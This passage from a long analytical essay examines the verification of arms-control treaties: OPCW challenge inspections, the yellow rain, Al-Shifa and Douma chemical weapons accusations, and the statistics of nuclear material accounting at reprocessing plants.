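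Routine inspections cover only declared sites. For undeclared sites, the treaty lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice, and a larger team can work around the clock for up to 84 hours. According to the British guide, no state has ever requested one of these inspections. The OPCW recorded no requests in 2024, and the director-general mentioned none when he reviewed its work in March 2026.

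Governments have had suspicions. OPCW reported for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, yet nobody requested a challenge inspection there. Britain and other members have held practice inspections, and OPCW trains its staff for real ones, so lack of preparation doesn't convincingly explain the absence of requests. The voting rules aren't much of an obstacle either. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it, whereas an inspection under the test-ban treaty needs a vote of approval.

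A better explanation is that governments have had other options. Ukraine asked for technical help in identifying chemicals from the battlefield, and the OPCW made three visits to provide it. Members discussed allegations about Sudan through the treaty's consultation procedure. In Syria, the OPCW set up special missions, including one that names perpetrators when it has "reasonable grounds". But these cases mostly concerned the alleged use of chemical weapons, so the other options don't fully explain why no government has demanded to see a suspicious factory.

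The risk to the accuser may explain the rest. A government that requests a challenge inspection must name a site and may have to reveal how it learned about it. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks reckless, even though managed access may have left some doubt. The American accusation over Novaya Zemlya in 1997 showed how embarrassing a mistake can be. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because governments seldom announce the requests they decided not to make. The threat of a challenge inspection may also have deterred some violations, but the absence of requests is not evidence that it did.

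### Confirming declarations or finding violations

Critics object that routine inspections are better at confirming declarations than at finding violations. The 2015 working group similarly argued that the OPCW should assess all the relevant information about a country, not the result of a single inspection. It recommended drawing on public sources and visiting the government offices that compile declarations. Some governments had interpreted the rules in ways that left whole types of plant undeclared, and inspectors can't select an undeclared plant for a routine inspection.

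The group also thought inspectors could use their time better. It suggested exempting makers of soap, urea and food, which were included in the fourth category. A growing number of plants made small amounts of very potent drug ingredients, such as strong opioids. These plants might matter much more to the treaty, but the thresholds are based on tonnage.

The inspection results alone can't settle whether the critics are right, although the true number of violations may well be zero. Suppose that inspectors had chosen their 200 sites at random and would have recorded an uncertainty at any site that was breaking the treaty. Finding none would then mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than about 1.5 per cent of sites, or about 75 of the 5,072, were in violation. If inspectors would notice only half of all violations, the limit would double to about 150 sites.

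British officials describe inspections as a way to build confidence and deter violations, which is reasonable. Inspections let compliant governments demonstrate their compliance and put violators at risk of a visit. For the average site in the fourth category, the chance of a visit is about 3 per cent a year, or 27 per cent over ten years if each year's selection is independent. That is a modest deterrent, though riskier sites should be more likely to be selected. The chance of such a visit does little to deter a government that uses an undeclared site, for which the intended remedy is a challenge inspection.

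### Proposals for using AI

OPCW has looked for ways that AI could help with this work. In 2024 it launched a research competition and, with Morocco, held a conference in Rabat on AI and the treaty. These efforts led to a working group, which began in January 2025 (OPCW 2025). The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW 2026), came out in March 2026. It covered data reliability, combining data from different sources, predicting the properties of molecules, and training by simulation, among other subjects, according to slides from OPCW (2026) and the director-general's statement.

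*Mind the Chemical Gap*, a blog post by osint4cbrne, describes the report as optimistic about using AI to sift declarations and corroborate reports of attacks. The post criticizes safety tests of the most advanced AI models for mostly neglecting chemical weapons and never testing whether the models can help detect them. The OPCW already has one AI-supported system, introduced in 2025, which scans scientific papers, patents and news for relevant technology. The system partly meets the advisers' recommendation, made ten years earlier, to use public sources more widely.

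Software looks most promising for sifting declarations. It could compare the hundreds of mismatched transfers with earlier ones and suggest which are probably clerical errors. Training it to recognise violations would be much harder, because routine inspections have produced few, if any, confirmed examples to learn from. Software could look for unusual plants instead, but most of those are presumably innocent. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 5,072 inspectable sites, there would be about 50 false alarms, few enough for the OPCW to visit them all within its normal yearly programme.

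## Accusations based on chemical samples: yellow rain, Al-Shifa and Syria

Investigators of an alleged attack or secret factory seldom have the safeguards of a routine inspection, in which both sides watch the sample being taken and keep a portion. Their sample may come from a refugee or a spy weeks after the event, and the accused government can deny that it came from the site.

Investigators therefore rely on a chain of custody, a record of who held a sample at every stage between collection and the laboratory's report. An unbroken record makes it hard to argue that someone swapped or contaminated the sample on the way, and the OPCW tests its outside laboratories on how well they keep one. But the record starts only when someone trustworthy takes charge of the sample, so any account of what happened to it earlier depends on testimony.

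After an alleged attack, the chemists also search for any chemical that might have been the poison, scheduled or not, according to the OPCW laboratory's poster. This wider search creates more chances of a false match.

### Yellow spots from Laos

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces of attacking people in Laos and Cambodia with toxins. Many of the witnesses were Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists in Laos. They said aircraft had sprayed a yellow rain that made people ill and killed some. Two American reports in 1982 listed about 400 alleged attacks since 1975 and named the poison as trichothecenes, toxins that certain moulds make naturally.

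*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) gives a detailed account of the evidence. Meselson and Robinson are parties to the dispute, since Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, helped find the innocent explanation. But much of their evidence comes from declassified American telegrams and from government laboratories, including American ones.

No Western observer saw an attack. The physical evidence was mainly leaves and bark with yellow spots a few millimetres across, which refugees and soldiers handed to officials, and blood and urine from people who said they were victims. Most of the Hmong had trekked a long way to Thailand, so the chain of custody began weeks after the alleged attacks and far from the alleged sites.

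The early interviews were poor too. A US Army team interviewed only refugees its interpreters had selected for saying they had witnessed attacks. The second question on its form, "Where were you when it happened?", presupposed that there had been an attack.

### Positive results from one laboratory

Almost all the positive results came from a laboratory at the University of Minnesota. In 1983 it reported trichothecenes in nearly 40 per cent of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. Its highest reading was 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2, in yellow material from an alleged attack in Laos.

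Other laboratories could not repeat these results. The US Army's chemical laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down found none in about 50 environmental and 20 biomedical samples, and Swedish and French government laboratories found none either. The Army and Porton Down each tested a portion of the material with the highest reading and found nothing, although their methods should have detected a few parts per million of T-2.

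Chance is a poor explanation for this. If 40 per cent of blood and urine samples had contained the toxins, a laboratory testing 20 of them at random would have had only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of finding no toxins in any of them.

Contamination is a better explanation for the toxins the Minnesota laboratory found. In the previous four years, the laboratory had published more than 20 papers on work with much larger amounts of the same toxins, and traces may have stayed on its equipment. The Army and Porton Down found that they needed new glassware for every analysis to get reliable results.

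Samples from people with no alleged exposure should have revealed a problem like this. The American government and the Minnesota laboratory said these controls had all tested negative. But in 1987 an analyst at the US military's medical intelligence centre counted 24 control subjects out of 146 (16 per cent) who had tested positive. He concluded that the blood and urine results could not be used as evidence of an attack.

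Alleged victims tested positive more than twice as often as controls, which could support the accusation, but the comparison is weak because one figure counts samples published by 1983 and the other counts people tested up to 1985. The refugees also gave their samples weeks after the alleged attacks. When Army researchers injected monkeys with T-2, its main breakdown product left the blood so quickly that testing for it was useful for only about six hours. Contamination or recently eaten mouldy food would therefore explain a positive result better than an attack would.

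### Bee droppings

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down put one of the yellow spots under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples, and all were mainly pollen.

American officials made the pollen part of the accusation by suggesting that the attackers had added it so that toxic particles would lodge in the lungs. An intelligence analyst called the result a "very clever, clever mixture". As with the charge that China decoupled its nuclear tests, the accusers counted awkward evidence in their favour.

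Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. No two spots had the same mixture of pollen, even on a single leaf, which would be strange for a weapon made in a Soviet factory. The grains were also hollow. Honeybees digest the contents of pollen grains and excrete the shells. When Meselson's group described the spots to Thomas Seeley, a bee biologist at Yale, he said they were bee droppings.

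In March 1984 Meselson, Seeley and a Thai bee expert went to Thailand to find out whether bees could produce anything like rain. Near Chiang Mai they saw huge numbers of wild bees leave their nests, fly almost out of sight and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. A newspaper report from the time, *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, described a five-minute shower that fell on Meselson and left about 200 spots per square metre. An American government team later saw such showers too. When investigators showed bee droppings to refugees who had reported attacks, the refugees identified the droppings as the poison.

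According to the magazine Distillations, Meselson's team found no significantly higher concentration of mould toxins on the spotted leaves than on other plants in the region.

Some villagers in China's Jiangsu province had made the same mistake in 1976. They thought aircraft had sprayed yellow poison on them, until scientists from Nanjing found pollen in the drops and traced them to bees. The scientists published their findings in 1977, four years before Haig's speech, but Western investigators learned of the paper only in 1983.

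Bee droppings account for the spots but not for the illnesses and deaths. From 1983 to 1986 a joint team from the State and Defense Departments worked in Thailand, re-interviewing witnesses and looking for others who had been in the same places. One man who had earlier said he saw attacks on a village "with his own eyes" now said he had heard about them from others. Three families who had lived ten metres apart could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. The team investigated 36 suspected attacks in one seven-month period and found no medical confirmation of any. Its doctors attributed the symptoms they examined to smoke, explosions, heat and battle fatigue.

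In late 1985 the team told Washington that its information about the Hmong was too incomplete or implausible to support any conclusion. Meselson and Robinson learned this from declassified telegrams, because the American government never announced it.

### Who still defends the accusation

The American government repeated the charge in its 1987 report on Soviet compliance (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, *Yellow Rain*, 1987). Tucker (2001) noted that the government had still not retracted its assessment of Southeast Asia. More recently, some writers on the Hmong have complained that popular accounts present the bee explanation as proven and offer no scientific alternative.

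The medical intelligence centre had two main defences. The first was that the toxins had decomposed before other laboratories tested for them. But pure T-2 is stable, and Meselson and Robinson knew of no experiment in which it broke down under the storage conditions. The second was that the attacks had mostly stopped by 1983, when the careful interviews began. This is harder to refute, because nobody could go back and investigate the earlier attacks properly, but accepting it means trusting the early testimony of people whose later testimony proved unreliable under questioning.

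The suspicion had some basis, because the Soviet Union was running a huge illegal biological weapons programme, although no evidence has emerged that the programme worked on trichothecenes. Some refugees also described red, green or white smoke, which had nothing to do with bees and may have come from tear gas, phosphorus or the rockets that pilots use to mark targets. Nobody can prove that no toxin attack took place, but although the interviews summarised in Haig's report mostly described rockets, nobody ever recovered an authenticated chemical munition.

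### A soil sample from Khartoum

On 20 August 1998, US cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, in retaliation for the bombing of two American embassies in Africa. US officials said the plant was producing EMPTA, an ingredient of the nerve agent VX, and the evidence they published was a soil sample.

The chemistry journalist Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reported that the soil had supposedly been collected two months before the strike and was analysed in a laboratory a month later. Officials gave few other details. According to WSWS (1999), a socialist news site strongly critical of the strike, a CIA operative took the sample outside the factory.

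Outsiders could not trace the sample's chain of custody. They also did not know whether the laboratory had run blanks, whether a second laboratory had confirmed the result, or whether soil from elsewhere in Khartoum would have tested positive too. Sudan had no portion of the sample to test.

Critics offered several innocent explanations. American officials had said that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use, but WSWS (1998), citing *The New York Times*, reported that the OPCW disagreed. A former US Army chemical weapons expert also thought it quite possible to confuse EMPTA with a related chemical, according to an internet newsgroup message that the chemist Bizzigotti (1998) replied to.

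A later version of this theory is that the CIA mistook the weedkiller Roundup for EMPTA. That seems unlikely if the laboratory used a mass spectrometer competently, because EMPTA contains sulphur and Roundup's active ingredient does not. But nobody can rule out a mix-up without seeing the measurements.

The best objection is that EMPTA breaks down quickly in soil. In a study commissioned by the factory's owner, Salah Idris, a European laboratory added EMPTA to soil from Sudan and could recover less than 2 per cent of it after five days. If it kept disappearing at that rate, less than one part in ten billion would be left after a month. Cold or dry storage might have slowed the breakdown, but the United States never explained how it had kept the sample.

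EMPTA breaks down into EMPA, which probably lasts for years. Porton Down had already shown that such traces survive when it found a breakdown product of the nerve agent sarin, at 6 to 200 parts per billion, in soil from a Kurdish village four years after an Iraqi attack. Human Rights Watch, which helped to publicise the Kurdish results, quoted Porton's scientists as saying they had never before found traces of nerve agent breakdown products in soil.

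Thomas Tullius, a chemist at Boston University, oversaw the Al-Shifa study. It used samples from 13 locations, including a septic tank that had survived the strike and collected chemicals from all over the plant. The laboratories found neither EMPTA nor EMPA. They also tested for 25 organophosphorus pesticides, the family of commercial chemicals most likely to include a look-alike.

Idris paid for this work and had an interest in the result. But the laboratories he hired took many samples and checked that their methods suited the local soil, and outsiders could examine the reasoning, which is much more than the American government offered. The negative results are strong evidence against production at the plant. They are weaker evidence against a spill outside it or a shipment that passed nearby, though neither would show that the factory had made anything illegal.

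Former President Jimmy Carter called for an independent investigation. According to the Acronym Institute, national security adviser Sandy Berger dismissed the idea on 18 September and said the government had "overwhelming grounds" for the strike. He may have had other, secret evidence. On the public evidence, the charge that Al-Shifa made a nerve agent ingredient is unproven and probably wrong.

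The plant had produced much of Sudan's medicine for people and animals, so a mistake would have been very costly.

### The two investigations in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets carrying sarin killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Other countries had removed the chemicals it declared by the following year, and later destroyed them all. Reports of chemical attacks continued, and many involved chlorine.

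The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission investigated these reports to establish whether anyone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but not who. In June 2018 the treaty's members told the organisation to identify the perpetrators too, and its Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. The team investigates cases that an earlier joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations left unresolved, and in which the mission has found that chemical weapons were used or were likely used.

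Chlorine is a difficult case because it has many lawful uses, such as treating drinking water. A chlorine cylinder found in a bombed town might have belonged to a waterworks, so investigators need to know how it broke as well as what was in it. After an attack in Kafr Zeita in October 2016, the mission obtained a cylinder engraved with the formula for chlorine gas. According to the OPCW (2022), independent laboratories analysed samples, and other specialists examined the damage using mechanical studies and computer simulations. The mission concluded that mechanical force had burst the cylinder and that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used it as a weapon.

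### The "reasonable grounds" standard

Both investigations use "reasonable grounds" as their standard of proof, and nobody has attached a probability to it. The OPCW (2023) describes it as a sufficient and reliable body of information, and says international fact-finding bodies consistently use this standard.

At the International Criminal Court, reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime are enough for an arrest warrant, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A finding by the OPCW's team is therefore closer to a case for prosecuting someone than to a guilty verdict. The team has no power to assign criminal responsibility or to make a final finding that a state broke the treaty. It repeated these limits in its fifth report (OPCW 2026), which concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the Kafr Zeita cylinder.

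Reports of the findings often overstate their certainty. Rozei (2023), in *OPCW Confirms More Syrian Chemical Weapons Use*, wrote that investigators had "confirmed" an attack in Douma, when they had found only reasonable grounds to believe it happened.

The lower threshold seems right for this purpose. A published finding can do real harm to an innocent government, but the government can answer it, and the treaty's members still decide what to do. If investigators had to meet a criminal standard of proof without police powers or access to the site, a government could avoid almost any finding by keeping them out.

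### Two cylinders in Douma

The attack in Douma, a rebel-held city near Damascus, took place on 7 April 2018 during a government offensive. Members of the Fact-Finding Mission reached the site about two weeks later. In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. It found no trace of nerve agents.

Chlorine gas soon blows away, so the chemists had to look for compounds it forms by reacting with materials such as wood. Bleach and other ordinary products can leave some of the same compounds. A single positive sample therefore proves little, and investigators need to compare samples from different places and check whether they fit the other evidence.

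In January 2023, the later team reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two yellow cylinders on residential buildings. One hit a roof without going all the way through, burst, and quickly released chlorine into the building below. The gas killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name. The other cylinder broke through the roof of an empty building into an apartment and leaked slowly because it had only partly ruptured.

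The team used data on 70 samples, statements from 66 witnesses and more than 19,000 files. It modelled how the gas would spread through the building. It also used test drops of cylinders and computer simulations of their paths to check whether the damage fitted a fall from a helicopter. But it never examined the buildings itself, because Syria refused to let it in. For evidence from the site, it depended largely on what the Fact-Finding Mission had collected.

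### The dissenting inspectors

Two OPCW inspectors who had worked on the case disagreed with the 2019 report. In an engineering assessment that leaked that year, Ian Henderson judged it more probable that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. The other inspector, who had helped draft an early version of the report, complained that managers had removed important doubts. He thought the chlorine compounds were present at very low levels and the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine.

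The OPCW replied in 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. It said that Henderson was not a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and had played only a minor supporting role, and that most of the investigation took place after the other man had left. Both, it said, had therefore based their conclusions on incomplete information.

This was relevant but did not answer the objections, since someone who misses the later work can still be right about the cylinders. The 2023 report addressed the objections more directly by assessing whether the chemical data could fit a staged scene, whether the symptoms had another cause, and whether the cylinders could have arrived some other way. The team said it had pursued the alternatives suggested by Syria and other governments and found no concrete information to support them.

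Syria's explanations were hard to reconcile. According to the Bangkok Post, it claimed that rebels and rescue workers had brought in dead bodies and filmed them, or that an Islamist chemical weapons factory had been hit.

New Lines Magazine's *A Notorious Syria Conspiracy Theory Is Definitively Debunked* treats the whole controversy as a Russian disinformation campaign. Russia did promote the objections, but that is irrelevant to whether a cylinder could have made a particular hole in a roof. The 2023 conclusion is convincing mainly because it explains the cylinders, the damage, the chlorine compounds and the deaths together. Anyone who claims the attack was staged would have to explain how 43 identifiable people died in the building under a burst chlorine cylinder.

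Outsiders still have to take some of this on trust, because parts of the report are redacted and the OPCW does not disclose which laboratories analyse its samples. This secrecy protects witnesses and laboratories, but it also makes it harder to convince people who doubt the OPCW's independence.

### What inspectors found after Assad's fall

President Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors visit places that Assad's government had never declared. The inspectors now had 26 declared locations to consider and more than 100 others that might have been involved in chemical weapons work. By late May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

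Some samples came from decaying buried barrels. Analysis of the first set, from August 2025, indicated a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. In January 2026 inspectors went back for four more samples, and the OPCW's outside laboratories found signs of a second agent.

In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that by September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. In November the OPCW's director-general praised the country's cooperation, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying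 chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

These discoveries show that the OPCW was right to refuse for years to accept Syria's declaration as complete. Inspectors doubted it because of gaps and contradictions in what Syria told them. They had listed 26 unresolved issues since 2014, and only seven had been settled by May 2026. The discoveries also weaken any argument that assumes the old government was honest. But a hidden stock of bombs is not direct evidence about the two chlorine cylinders in Douma. That case still depends on the samples, the witnesses and the ballistics.

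Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and was too quick to assign blame for the newly found material. Syria's new government does have an interest in blaming the old one, so a careful chain of custody matters here too. Maintaining one has already proved difficult, as Syria reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and its army opened an investigation. Inspectors also had to leave the country for several weeks in the spring because of threats to their safety.

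Documents may eventually show what samples cannot, such as who ordered an attack. Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents by October, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). For the Kafr Zeita report, Syria cooperated for the first time with the team that identifies perpetrators, according to Table.Media's *OPCW* (2026).

Syrian prosecutors may now try people for chemical attacks, and they will need stronger evidence than the OPCW's investigators did. Abdulghany (2026) argues in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* that prosecutors should charge a detainee with using chemical weapons only if they can identify a specific incident and the evidence for it.

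## Accounting for plutonium and uranium

Chemical inspectors compare a plant's stocks with its records, then judge whether a missing tonne matters. Nuclear inspectors make the same comparison, but the IAEA also has numerical goals for how large a loss they should detect, how soon, and how often they may raise a false alarm. At the largest plants, a yearly stocktaking falls far short of those goals.

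Nuclear material is hard to account for at plants that handle it in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, because staff have to measure it instead of counting items. Fuel arrives at a power reactor in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count, so any mismatch with the books points to a mistake or a possible violation. A reprocessing plant, however, chops up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in nitric acid and separates out the plutonium, which makes up about 1 per cent of the spent fuel. Another kind of bulk plant mixes plutonium powder with uranium powder to make mixed-oxide fuel for reactors.

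### The material balance

About once a year, the operator of a bulk plant cleans out the equipment, measures all the nuclear material and calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

The first three terms give the amount that should be there according to the plant's records, and the last is the amount the staff measure. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and sends out 7,900 kg in products and waste. It should have 400 kg left. If the staff measure only 385 kg, the MUF is 15 kg. If they measure 410 kg, the MUF is −10 kg, an apparent gain.

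In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) says it expects a nonzero MUF at a bulk plant. No measurement is exact, and some material ends up where it is hard to measure. Some powder, which the industry calls holdup, sticks to equipment and collects in cracks. Some plutonium goes into scrap and waste. A little is also lost to radioactive decay, since the isotope plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years.

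Sometimes the measurement method is at fault. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that the IAEA learned the operator of a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, was filtering samples before analysing them. The filter removed specks of undissolved fuel, so any plutonium in them went unmeasured and later passed into the waste.

Reprocessing plants also have trouble accounting for the plutonium they receive, because nobody can directly measure all of it inside a sealed fuel assembly. The reactor's owner estimates the amount from how the fuel was used, and the reprocessing plant measures it after dissolving the fuel. Accountants record the gap between these two figures separately, as the shipper-receiver difference.

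### How measurement errors combine

If the errors in the four terms of the balance are independent, the standard deviation of MUF is

σ(MUF) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄²)

where σ₁ to σ₄ are the standard deviations of the four terms. Errors of 3 kg and 4 kg therefore combine to 5 kg, not 7, because they partly cancel on average. At a large plant the receipts and shipments usually dominate, since far more plutonium passes through in a year than is there at any one time.

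Errors also build up within each term, and systematic errors build up faster than random ones. Random errors vary from one measurement to the next, while systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument, stay the same. Suppose the plant receives its 8,000 kg in 400 batches of 20 kg and measures each to within 1 per cent, or 0.2 kg. If the errors are random, they add up to 0.2 × √400 = 4 kg over the year. If every batch shares the same 1 per cent error, the total is off by 80 kg. Taking more measurements doesn't reduce a systematic error, just as adding seismic stations doesn't reduce the model error in a comparison of magnitudes.

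The IAEA's glossary lists the overall uncertainty the agency expects when a plant closes its material balance, as a share of the material involved. It is 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for making plutonium fuel, 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing, 4 per cent for stored scrap and 25 per cent for stored waste. These standards date from the 1970s and reflect what plants could achieve in normal operation.

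### Goals for quantity and time

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. For uranium below that level, which needs further enrichment for use in a weapon, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These quantities allow for losses in manufacturing.

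The deadlines for detection depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) lists them as one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium. The IAEA may allow more time in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

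Cochran criticises both sets of numbers. He cites an earlier proposal by his organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their existing values. He also argues that a month is longer than a well-prepared state would need to make the parts, but too short for diplomats to stop it. A plant that balances its nuclear material accounts once a year could not meet a one-month deadline even with perfect instruments.

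The goals for error rates came from outside experts who advise the IAEA. They recommended a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion (the removal of nuclear material from peaceful use) and a false alarm rate below 5 per cent, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman's *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014). Cochran points out that the experts proposed numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and that the IAEA accepted them as such.

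### Why a loss must be 3.3 standard deviations

The two error rates together determine the smallest loss a balance can reliably detect. Suppose an honest plant's MUF follows a bell curve centred on zero. Only 5 per cent of the curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations (σ) above its centre, so inspectors who want a 5 per cent false alarm rate should set their alarm threshold at 1.645σ.

A real loss moves the whole curve upward by the amount lost. For 95 per cent of the curve to lie above the threshold, its new centre must be another 1.645σ higher. The smallest loss that meets both goals is therefore

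1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

Stricter goals increase the detectable loss. The IAEA's glossary gives 1 per cent as an example of a suitable false alarm rate, which would raise the threshold to 2.33σ and the detectable loss to almost 4σ.

### Miller's calculation

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this formula to a reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, retells the argument. The plant would handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. With an uncertainty of 1 per cent, σ is 80 kg, and the smallest loss that meets both goals is

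3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

or 33 significant quantities. Miller's own figure was 246 kg, which implies a throughput nearer 7.5 tonnes, but that is still more than 30 significant quantities.

The balance can detect smaller losses, but not reliably. A loss of 80 kg would trigger the alarm about a quarter of the time. A loss of 8 kg would trigger it about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when there is no loss. The uncertainty would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent for a yearly balance to detect a loss of 8 kg reliably.

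The IAEA knew about the problem and for a time used a looser goal based on what measurements could achieve. James Lovett, a former IAEA official, wrote in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990) that this goal was 250 kg for a large reprocessing plant. He thought 0.3 per cent was a realistic uncertainty by then, which would have lowered the goal to about 75 kg. But the IAEA had decided in the mid-1980s not to update the goal, on the grounds that an update would penalise operators for measuring well. By 1991 its inspection criteria no longer mentioned the goal. Lyman suggests that dropping it could be seen as a way to hide how poor the capabilities were.

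Inspectors can detect much smaller losses at small plants. The plant at Karlsruhe produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year, so with the same 1 per cent uncertainty, the smallest detectable loss is about 10 kg, close to the goal.

Uranium plants have an easier target too. At an enrichment plant that handled 10 tonnes of uranium-235 a year, with the expected uncertainty of 0.2 per cent, accounting could detect a loss of about 66 kg, which is within the 75 kg goal. The greater worry is that the operators might secretly make highly enriched uranium. In the early 1980s, six countries and two inspectorates agreed that inspectors should make four to twelve unannounced visits a year to the centrifuge halls, and that operators should let them in within two hours. David Swindle, a technical adviser to that project, reported in the same issue of the American Physical Society journal that most of the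 countries were slow to put this into practice.

### Closing the books every week

A plant can detect smaller losses by closing the balance more often, so that less material passes through between stocktakings. If the 8-tonne plant did this 50 times a year, each balance would cover 160 kg, 1 per cent of which is 1.6 kg. The detectable loss would then be 3.29 × 1.6 kg, or about 5.3 kg.

But each balance is another chance of a false alarm. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate at every balance, an honest plant would have 2.5 false alarms a year on average and a 92 per cent chance of at least one. To keep the rate for the whole year at 5 per cent, inspectors would have to lower the rate at each balance to about 0.1 per cent. That would put the threshold at about 3.1σ and the detectable loss at about 4.7σ, or 7.6 kg, which is only just below a significant quantity.

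These calculations overstate how well the method works. They leave out the error in measuring the material inside the plant each time. They also treat the balances as independent, although each closing inventory is the opening inventory for the next balance, so a single bad reading can make material appear to be missing one week and in surplus the next.

A full stocktaking of a large plant also takes about a week, so nobody could do one every week. Lovett proposed leaving the plant running and estimating its contents from the volume and concentration of the liquid in its storage tanks, which hold most of the plutonium. This method is called near-real-time accountancy.

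Frequent balances help most against a sudden loss. If 8 kg disappeared evenly over 50 balances, each would be short by only 0.16 kg, a tenth of its standard deviation. Adding up the results doesn't solve the problem, because the errors add up too. Random errors would reach about 11 kg by the end of the year, and systematic ones could reach 80 kg, as in the yearly balance.

Statisticians therefore look for a change in the pattern. A constant measurement error makes the running total of MUF rise or fall at a steady rate, while a new loss changes that rate. Lovett reported that most specialists favoured Page's test, which keeps a score:

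new score = old score + latest result − allowance

The latest result is the MUF minus the value predicted from the plant's past record, measured in standard deviations. The allowance is a small constant that absorbs ordinary fluctuations. The score never drops below zero, and inspectors investigate if it exceeds a set limit. A run of small shortfalls can therefore raise an alarm even if none of them would do so alone.

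Lovett cites an estimate that near-real-time accountancy could detect a loss of 18 kg within a week or 24 kg over a year, even with a 1 per cent measurement uncertainty. That is about a tenth of Miller's figure, but still two or three significant quantities. Lovett's main worry about Page's test was that it might be too sensitive. The test also needs a trustworthy record of the plant's normal operation for comparison.

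### Checking the operator's figures

All these calculations use the operator's numbers, which an operator diverting plutonium might falsify. A falsified balance can look perfect, but some containers will hold less than the records state. Inspectors therefore measure randomly chosen containers and compare the results with the declared values.

The IAEA's glossary gives an approximate formula for how many to check:

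n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and d is the smallest number of containers that would have to be empty for a significant quantity to be missing. For a store of 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, d is 4. Inspectors would need to check 44 containers for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one empty container, or 16 for a 50 per cent chance.

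Inspectors can easily spot an empty container, but a slight shortage is much harder to detect, so they combine quick checks of many containers with precise measurements of a few. They also add up the differences between their results and the operator's, then subtract the total from the declared MUF to get their own MUF estimate. If either side's measurements are poor, the errors can still hide a real loss.

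Seals and cameras reduce how much inspectors have to remeasure. An intact seal on a tank is evidence that nobody has opened the tank since the last visit, and a camera over a storage pool records any movement of fuel. According to Kuperman and colleagues, many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals or cameras to work, so these devices can usefully supplement accounting but not replace it.

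Operating records can also help. At Karlsruhe, IAEA inspectors copied readings by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks, and several times used the readings to resolve a discrepancy or confirm what the operator had said. The charts belonged to the operator, but Ehinger and Johnson think falsifying so many of them consistently would have taken great effort.

### Plutonium dust at Tokai

The mixed-oxide fuel plant at Tokai, north of Tokyo, started up in 1988, and its operators soon noticed unusually large amounts of plutonium powder left in the equipment. With help from Los Alamos, they built a system to measure the powder from outside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle plutonium. By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg, almost nine significant quantities.

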